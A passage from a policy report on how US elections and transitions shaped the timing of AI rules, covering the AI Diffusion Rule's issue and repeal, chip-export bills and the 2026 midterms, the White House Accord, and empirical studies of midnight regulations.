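| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan | Almost no restrictions | Almost no restrictions |
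| Most of the world | India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Small orders allowed, larger ones capped | Licence required, and normally refused |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Tight restrictions, as before | Licence required, and normally refused |

The caps applied to the middle group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that a buyer there could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without an individual licence. Because chips differ so much in computing power, the rule measured this allowance in total processing performance. Beyond that, each country could import up to 50,000 chips. A company in the middle group that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know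 About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*. Officials chose that number so that the company could train a model about a year behind the best ones.

American cloud companies could build much more abroad if they obtained a trusted status, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied group combined. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the group.

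The control on model weights was new. It applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The rule exempted open models, since anyone can download them. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

The Biden administration wanted to sell American technology widely while keeping it away from China. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said the world's AI should run "on American rails". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described the rule as turning chip sales into a diplomatic tool, because foreign companies and governments would have to accept American terms to get chips. The rule was also meant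 to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Council on Foreign Relations gave the example of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which could legally do this in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

### Why the rule came a week before the handover

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that agencies had met many times over eight months to write the restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. That puts the start of the work in about May 2024, which was probably already too late to keep the rule safe from the Congressional Review Act. Sullivan also told Bloomberg News (*Biden Aide*) that officials had argued among themselves about how to calibrate the rule.

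When a reporter asked about consulting Trump's team, Sullivan cited a critical window in the competition with China as the reason for not leaving the decision to the next administration, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*. Defense One (2025) reported estimates at the time that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the new administration had started its own rule from scratch and taken as long as Biden's had, much of that lead might have disappeared before any restriction took effect.

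The 120-day delay before compliance was a compromise. In the rule, the bureau gave a technical reason, saying that companies needed time to understand a complex regulation and comment on it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more open about the handover. She hoped the next administration would use the time to hear from experts, companies and partner countries, and fully expected it to make changes (The Washington Times, 2025).

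Raimondo and Sullivan did not expect the new administration to start over. Sullivan told Bloomberg he would be surprised if the new team looked at the evidence for 120 days and decided it did not need the rule at all. He thought both parties shared the concern about China and most company bosses accepted the basic need for trade restrictions.

Trump would be in office for 115 of those 120 days, so Biden's officials left him the final decision. But they also set the default, since the rule would apply from 15 May if he did nothing. An outgoing New Zealand government in the same position would have had to consult the incoming one and follow its wishes.

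### Withdrawal two days before the deadline

For most of the 120 days, Trump's officials gave little sign of what they would do. A later analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described competing factions within the administration and few public signals beyond a wish to rewrite the rule. The analysis recommended keeping some form of country groups, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and doing more to stop smuggling.

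The administration chose to withdraw the whole rule. On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told its staff not to enforce it, and the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Kessler calling Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Kharon, a trade-risk research company, the bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

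Public comment had little visible effect on this decision. The comment period was still open when the bureau announced the withdrawal, and the rule's official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists only 67 comments. Private lobbying probably mattered more. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had fought the rule hard, and Kharon notes that the bureau's reasons echoed the industry's criticisms. Diplomacy may also have contributed. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the withdrawal, and Nvidia announced that it would sell chips to Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia was in the middle group, so the caps could have restricted such sales.

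Neither factor would probably have defeated the rule without the election. Biden's officials had published it despite objections from Oracle, Nvidia and the semiconductor industry's trade association.

The bureau kept export controls and issued three guidance documents along with the withdrawal. The first warned that companies might need a licence to provide chips or cloud services for training Chinese AI models if they knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The second said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world probably broke American law. The third listed warning signs of smuggling.

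### Eighteen months on the books

The formal repeal came a year and a half later. Until then, the rule stayed in the federal code but the bureau declined to enforce it, which caused a problem that neither administration seems to have intended.

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, even if the buyer was a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide licensing system. When the bureau stopped enforcing that system, companies could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied.

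On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the handover, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement for advanced chips had applied all along. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), attributed the ambiguity about whether it applied to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. By then Chinese AI companies might have bought some of Nvidia's best processors through foreign subsidiaries without licences, according to Quartz (2026). The guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice.

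The promised replacement was also slow to arrive. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 dealt with sales to China itself and eased some of them. The bureau had normally refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now consider each application if the seller met conditions on American supply, independent testing and remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. A draft rule on worldwide access to AI chips went to other agencies for review in late February. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March without explanation, according to AIBars' *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* (2026), which cited Reuters. The same administration was therefore having trouble agreeing on a replacement more than a year after the handover, although no election was delaying it.

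### The November 2026 rule

The replacement came in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). The announcement came twelve days after the midterm elections, but its immediate cause seems to have been a scandal. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the affair involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

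The rule changed the bureau's policy on cloud computing. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power did not count as exporting it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy American chips could therefore legally use the same chips in someone else's data centre abroad.

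Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 chips of the kind that Biden's officials used for their estimate of 1,700. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among them. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

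The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them to China. All five had been in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Trump administration therefore brought back a form of country groups, but based them on smuggling risk and covered far fewer countries.

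The same document formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which exporters had never had to comply with. It kept an exception that allows chips to move abroad for manufacturing, and it also kept the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm called some of the bureau's statements about past remote access contestable, so companies may challenge how the bureau treats deals made while the position was unclear.

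Like the Diffusion Rule, this was an interim final rule, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It took effect on the day of publication, whereas Biden's officials had given exporters four months to comply. Trump's officials had two more years in office, so they did not need to leave a decision to the next administration.

### How long each instrument took to undo

Regulations are normally harder to remove than executive orders. The 2025 handover followed this pattern only in part.

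| Instrument | Legal form | Date | What the Trump administration did | Days after the inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI order | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked it | 0 |
| Reporting by developers | Proposed regulation | September 2024 | Left it unfinished | None needed |
| Agencies' use of AI | Budget office memorandum | March 2024 | Replaced it, keeping much of the content | 73 |
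| AI Safety Institute | Office in the standards agency | November 2023 | Renamed and redirected it | 134 |
| AI data centres on federal land | Executive order | 14 January 2025 | Revoked it | 184 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | 15 January 2025 | Stopped enforcement, then repealed most of it | 113, then 668 |
| Checks by chip factories | Interim final rule | January 2025 | Kept it and made it stricter | Still in force |

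Each policy's legal form determined how quickly it could be undone, but the new government did not always act as soon as it could. Biden's order on data centres, signed six days before he left office, offered federal land to companies that also built clean energy facilities. Mondaq's *Biden Administration Makes Final Artificial Intelligence Moves* pointed out at the time that nothing would stop Trump from rolling it back. Trump could have revoked it on his first day, but waited until July 2025, when he issued his own order on data centres.

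The Diffusion Rule was easier to stop than an ordinary regulation because no exporter had yet had to comply. Kessler needed only to tell his staff not to enforce it. A court was unlikely to intervene, because companies rarely sue a government for failing to restrict them. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so Biden's officials could issue the rule quickly and Trump's could quickly abandon it. Senator Ted Cruz considered using the Congressional Review Act against the rule, but Congress did not need to act. The act's ban on similar rules might have been awkward for an administration planning a replacement.

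Biden's officials issued the rule on chip factories in the same week and the same legal form as the AI diffusion rule. It requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the export controls unless they can show otherwise, for example because a trusted company designed the chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together to cut China off from advanced computing. The factory rule was still in force in November 2026, when the bureau reduced the ways factories could overcome the presumption. Unlike the diffusion rule, it did not put dozens of friendly countries into a lower group or cap anyone's purchases. The new administration's opinion of a policy mattered more than whether Biden had issued it as an order or a regulation.

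### Whether Biden's officials should have waited

The best defence of the late rule is that it did not bind the next government. Nobody had to comply with the new limits until 15 May, and Trump's officials could change or cancel them before then, as they did. They also received a complete regulation that agencies had spent eight months preparing. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, described the administration's wider work similarly in Ezra Klein's New York Times interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said they had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it.

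Later events support part of this defence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned in early 2025 that if Trump dropped the whole framework, he would soon need another way to close the gaps in the controls on China. His administration did not restrict remote access until 22 months after it took office, and until then Chinese companies could keep renting computing power that the Diffusion Rule had aimed to restrict.

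The main objection came from Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, who complained that the government had issued a rule of this size without consulting industry and "only days before the change in administration". Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers. But the rule did come out days before the handover, after voters had chosen a president who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy, and it would have affected trade with most of the world. The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected to such an important change during a presidential transition. The 120 days do not fully solve this problem, because officials who inherit a complicated rule with a fixed deadline must spend their first months on their predecessors' priorities. Meanwhile, foreign governments and companies did not know how many chips they would be able to buy.

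The confusion over Chinese subsidiaries was a more practical problem. If Biden's officials had left the 2023 requirement where it was and added the new system beside it, withdrawing the system would have restored the earlier position. Trump's officials share the blame, since they could have clarified the 2023 requirement on the day they stopped enforcing the new system. But officials who write a rule in the last week of an administration have good reason to expect its withdrawal, and can write it so that withdrawal leaves earlier rules intact.

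They could also have issued a separate rule on remote access, without worldwide caps. It would have resembled the rule on chip factories and would have had a better chance of surviving the handover. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in January 2025 that Trump's officials might keep the provisions on cloud access even if they rejected the limits on chips and data centres.

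## United States: AI legislation and the 2026 midterm elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats are set to control both houses from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). The old Congress, which has Republican majorities, can still pass AI laws until 3 January 2027, when its unfinished bills lapse. Donald Trump remains president until January 2029.

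### AI bills before the vote

Members of both houses had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few got far. One early exception was the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The Senate had passed an earlier version in December 2024, but it lapsed because the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it within weeks, and it became law in May 2025, about five months later than it might have.

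The longest fight was over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump argued that the country's lead in AI would not last if 50 states made their own rules, according to a report by The Hill reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). In December he signed an executive order, which did not need Congress's approval, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

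In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that cut the proposed override of state AI laws to three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress passed a three-year override at the end of 2026, it would expire in late 2029, so the next president and a new Congress would decide whether to renew it.

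Bills on chip exports got further than bills on AI models.

| Measure | What it would do | Stage by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws | Passed the House in May 2025; the Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer chips to American companies before exporting them to China | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill; dropped from the final text |
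| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Override state AI laws for three years | Published in June 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and give Congress a say over other sales | Approved by a House committee; planned for the Senate's defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of AI chips sent abroad | Approved by a House committee; planned for the Senate's defence bill |
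| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Approved by a House committee; planned for the Senate's defence bill |

### The calendar around the vote

The leaders of each house of Congress set its calendar, and in election years they usually leave most of October free for campaigning. On 28 September the Senate was starting its last week in session before the midterms. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a weak one on what AI's electricity use costs consumers, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Two weeks earlier, McDaniel (2026) had found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it.

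The weeks between an election and the new Congress are called the lame-duck session, because members who have lost or are retiring still vote. In 2026 this period lasts 61 days and includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, so a bill that has not passed one house by November has little chance of passing on its own.

Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in January, but the committees have to start again. The effect of a lapse therefore depends on who runs the committees next. Democrats who want stricter rules on AI companies may lose little by waiting, because they will set the agenda in both houses. They will still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new majority to move towards lighter rules because of the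 threat of a veto. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith are more hopeful about a federal standard. They also expect tougher oversight of the industry, which Congress can carry out without the president's agreement.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures that could not pass alone. Each house prepares its own version, and senior members then negotiate a single text. Each house votes on that text as a whole, so a member who dislikes a chip provision has to oppose the entire bill to stop it.

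Congress has previously passed AI law in a lame-duck session as part of a defence bill. The National AI Initiative Act, which set up an office to coordinate federal AI research, was included in the bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020, after losing that year's election. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended.

The chip bills had support from both parties and reached the defence bill well before the 2026 vote, but an unrelated dispute held them up. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April with two more senators from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Banks's office, reported that by mid-July senior senators planned to put all three chip bills into a package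 of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill. Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Three months later the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

The White House also opposed the chip bills, Semafor noted after three conservative groups asked House leaders in August to keep them in the final text. Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) had presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as reinforcing Trump's policy of keeping the most advanced chips from China, but the bill would also limit his discretion. The Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that sales of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users reach the chips remotely.

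The opposition weakened in the month after the election. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Nvidia reinstated him eleven days after he resigned. On the day of his resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

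On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, as Politico reported in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who expected the final text within days. The agreed version would

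- ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft;
- act against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres;
- give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips;
- make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips abroad;
- give allies 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line.

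The negotiators also softened a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines in China. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would instead need American permission.

The scandal explains the timing of these approvals better than the election does. It concerned the company that the bills would affect most, and Johnson spoke on the day Huang resigned. It does not explain why the bills were ready, because both parties had been working on them since the spring. The election contributed the 3 January deadline, but its effect is easy to overstate because Congress often finishes the defence bill in December anyway. In 2025, when there was no federal election and bills did not expire at the end of the year, the Senate passed the defence bill on 17 December and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence*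 (2025).

The deadline matters if Trump objects. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so Congress would need to send it to him by about 21 December to leave time to override a veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubts that Trump will veto it. He told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump wants the military spending and money for the Iran war too much to refuse the bill. Trump's veto in 2020 is a reason for some caution. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

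### The White House Accord

Trump did not need Congress to make an agreement with AI companies. On 29 September, 35 days before the vote, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter). The accord is entirely voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

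The deadlines for carrying out the six companies' promises fall after the November election. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Voters therefore could not judge the promises by their results.

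A British, Canadian or Australian government could not comfortably have made such an agreement 35 days before a vote. In each country's most recent general election, the caretaker period had already begun by then. The comparison is limited because those elections could replace the government, while the midterms could not replace the president.

### Election or security

There is a good case that the accord was about security. On 14 July the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to share information about cyber threats, because AI systems were getting better at breaking through defences. On 4 August officials met the main AI companies and agreed an earlier voluntary framework for frontier AI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported this in the same week as news of further hacks by AI agents. The accord looks like the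 third step in a series that began almost four months before the vote and continued after it. If it had been only a campaign gesture, the White House would have had little reason to set deadlines in December.

The election may still have influenced the accord's date and form. Trump presented it at the White House with the heads of the technology companies, just as the Senate was about to leave without passing an AI law. A voluntary agreement gave him something to announce quickly. However, AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so it is less likely that the White House expected the accord to win many votes.

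The Democratic victory gave the White House another motive, which could explain the December announcement better than the September one. If auditors are at work and standards are in place when the new Congress takes up AI, the administration can argue that a law is unnecessary. It could also argue for a law, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. The timing is consistent with security concerns throughout and with electoral motives at some points, but only evidence from inside the administration could show how much each mattered.

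On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the firms that evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The election was 18 days away, so the company can hardly have expected Congress to pass the bill before then. The lame-duck session or the next Congress was a more realistic target.

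### Two state deadlines

Because Congress has not overridden state AI laws, state legislative calendars still affect the timing of AI policy, and in two cases they clearly changed when a law would take effect. One was Colorado's AI act, which passed in 2024 and was due to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers could not agree on changes in their 2025 regular session or in a special session that August, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. That gave them the whole next regular session, which ends in May, to try again.

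New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier AI, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, as the deadline for acting on that year's bills approached, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She was up for re-election in November 2026, but the deadline alone can explain when she signed.

### AI money in the campaign

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, became an early target of the AI industry's election spending when he ran for the US House. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national approach to AI instead of differing state laws. The network named Bores as a target in November 2025, but Hochul still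 signed the act a month later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which instead supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

Lawmakers' public statements do not show that spending on this scale made them more cautious. McDaniel found them more open to regulation in September 2026, at the height of the campaign. But some may have kept quiet or asked for weaker bills to avoid becoming targets, which their public statements would not reveal. Because groups on both sides were spending, it is also hard to credit either side with a change in what Congress was willing to do.

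The clearest link between industry money and a lost AI provision comes from lobbying in 2025, a year without a federal general election. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, and negotiators dropped it. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. By then Scott had agreed to put three tougher measures into the next defence bill.

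## What studies of other policy fields have measured

Canada, Australia, Britain, New Zealand and the United States have too few AI cases to show how elections usually affect the timing of policy. Researchers have far more data on American federal regulation, where agencies publish every rule with its date. Their studies find that agencies finish more rules just before a president leaves, but differ on how many more and whether those rules are worse.

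### The surge before a handover

Cochran (2001), in *The Cinderella Constraint*, counted pages in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules and notices, from 1948 onwards. The months from November to January had about 17 per cent more pages after presidential elections than in other years, after allowing for economic growth and party control. This average covers all presidential elections, including those that the sitting president won. In a second calculation, he estimated that pages rose by about 27 per cent when the whole cabinet left. The party in power made no difference.

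Page counts are a crude measure, because the journal also prints notices and blank pages, and rules that abolish other rules take up space too. O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, counted rules instead, using the reports that agencies filed on their regulatory work between 1983 and 2003. She compared how many rules ten of the busiest agencies finished between 1 November and 19 January each year. Her estimate implies that they finished about 42 per cent more rules in those weeks when a president was about to leave.

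O'Connell also found that agencies started fewer rules in a president's first year than in later years, probably because new agency heads need Senate approval and then time to learn the job. A president who unexpectedly loses may rush out new proposals. After George H. W. Bush lost in November 1992, the Interior Department published 62 proposals before he left office, even though he had officially suspended new regulation. It published 17 or 18 after each of the other four elections O'Connell examined.

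Her evidence on midterm elections is weaker. After the Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, Bill Clinton's cabinet departments finished slightly more rules before the new Congress met than in the same weeks of any other year of his presidency, including his last. But when she allowed for other factors, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Agencies did withdraw about twice as many unfinished rules after Congress changed hands. Trump's agencies have been in a similar position since November 2026, but evidence that comes largely from 1994 is a poor basis for predicting what they will do.

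Other researchers have looked only at major rules, those expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews executive agencies' major rules before publication. McLaughlin (2008), in *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time*, counted the major rules OIRA received each month from 1981 to 2007, and reported that the number rose by about 7 per cent before a new president took over.

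That 7 per cent is an arithmetical mistake. McLaughlin divided about six extra rules a month by 85, which his own table gives as the average for a whole year. The monthly average was about seven, so the number of rules almost doubled. The published version, *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity* (2011), corrects the result to say that submissions "nearly double".

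Miller and Pérez (2016), in *The Final Countdown*, found a still larger rise. Between November 1997 and January 2016, executive agencies issued about four major rules in an ordinary month and about twelve in each of the last three months before a new president took office. Independent agencies showed no significant rise. Their leaders usually serve staggered terms, and a president can normally dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect, so a handover does not remove them all at once. However, independent agencies issue only about one major rule a month, so a small rise would be hard to detect.

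Miller and Pérez also forecast that Barack Obama's agencies would issue about twelve major rules a month before he left office. In *Measuring the Obama Administration's Historic Midnight Surge*, published in The Regulatory Review, they reported that the agencies issued 41 major rules between 1 November 2016 and 19 January 2017, at roughly three times the administration's normal monthly rate.

### Why the figures differ

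| Study | Period | What it counts | Rise before a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 1948 to 2001 | Pages in the Federal Register | 17 per cent after any presidential election, 27 per cent if the whole cabinet leaves |
| O'Connell | 1983 to 2002 | Rules finished by ten agencies | About 42 per cent |
| McLaughlin | 1981 to 2007 | Major rules sent for review | Close to double |
| Miller and Pérez | 1997 to 2016 | Major rules issued by executive agencies | About triple |
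| The Regulatory Review | 2016 to 2017 | Major rules issued under Obama | About triple |

The rise in rulemaking at the end of a presidency is larger when studies count only major rules instead of pages. Page counts include routine business that continues at the same pace whoever is president, while major rules are the ones departing officials most want to finish. O'Connell also found a stronger surge among significant rules than among all rules.

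The studies also compare different things. Cochran's 17 per cent includes years when the president won re-election and had no deadline to meet. McLaughlin's totals are about twice as high as Miller and Pérez's, apparently because he counted proposals as well as final rules. An agency has less reason to hurry a proposal, since the next administration can drop it.

The exact figures are uncertain because changes of president are rare. Miller and Pérez's model is based on two handovers, and McLaughlin's on three. One of McLaughlin's three was from Ronald Reagan to George H. W. Bush, a fellow Republican, so it did not produce midnight rules in the strict sense. For a government deciding when to issue a significant AI rule, the threefold rise is the most relevant figure because it measures important rules that agencies finished.

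### Whether late rules are worse

A surge of rules could lower their quality if officials have less time to check each one. McLaughlin found that each extra major rule sent to the White House office in a month shortened the average review by about half a day. During Clinton's last months, reviews were about 25 days shorter than usual, roughly half the normal length. The Clinton result comes from a single handover, which covers three of the 168 months in his data.

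*Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (Tanglis, 2016), written for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, compared major rules cleared in the last months of the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations with other major rules. The late rules spent 47 days in final review, against 48 for the others, and took an average of 3.6 years to make, against 2.8.

Both results can be right because the two studies grouped rules by different dates. McLaughlin used the month in which the office received a rule, so one sent in December had only weeks to get through. Tanglis used the date on which the office finished its review, so his figures include rules that had been waiting since the summer. His average also combines opposite changes at the two handovers. Compared with earlier in the same year, final reviews took 11 days longer in Clinton's last months and 12 days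 less in Bush's.

Tanglis gives the example of an energy standard for washing machines that the Energy Department issued eight days before Clinton left office. The department had first asked for comments in November 1994 and had held several public workshops since. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman, cited the standard as a rule rushed through in less than six months, but he counted only from the formal proposal in October 2000.

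Agencies may also hold back finished work until after an election. O'Connell quotes a 1988 magazine report that the Reagan administration was hurrying out rules that had been "too hot to handle during the campaign". If that is common, part of the surge consists of rules that were delayed because of the election. American officials would then be postponing contentious decisions before a vote, as British and Australian ministers do, but without a convention that requires it.

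There is better evidence that the economic analysis of rules gets worse. Agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. Researchers at the Mercatus Center scored these estimates on a common scale and found that their quality dropped in the last months of an administration. The centre, at George Mason University, is generally sceptical of regulation and also published the papers by Cochran and McLaughlin. But other researchers have found the same weakness, and Miller and Pérez report that shorter reviews were associated with poorer analysis.

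A rule can be good even if its cost estimate is weak, and none of these studies measured how the rules worked afterwards. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Midnight Regulation Phenomenon* accepts that some late rules are not a problem, because they complete work that began years earlier.

### Rules begun early and rules begun late

That difference in starting dates is central to *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether agencies in a hurry give the public less chance to comment. It analyses 924 of a set of 962 rules that the White House office had reviewed around four changes of party between 2000 and 2020. For each rule, it records how long people had to comment, whether the agency extended that time, and whether the agency held a public hearing or meeting.

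Contrary to the study's hypothesis, the public had no less opportunity to take part in midnight rules than in others. People had an average of 85 days to comment on midnight rules and 79 days on other rules, a difference that could easily be chance. Agencies extended the comment period for 25 per cent of midnight rules and 16 per cent of the rest. They held hearings or meetings for 18 per cent of each group.

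Balla and colleagues argue that the date on which an agency finishes a rule is a poor guide to how it consulted, because it makes most decisions about consultation when it publishes the proposal. An agency that proposes a rule in a president's first year has time for a long comment period, even if it finishes the rule in the last week. They therefore looked separately at midnight rules proposed before the last two years of the presidential term. People had 139 days to comment on those, against 78 days for all other rules.

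One example is an Environmental Protection Agency rule that limited the agency's use of studies whose underlying data are not public. The agency proposed the rule early in Trump's first term, extended the comment period, held a hearing and published a revised proposal for more comments. It finished the rule in January 2021, and a court later struck it down.

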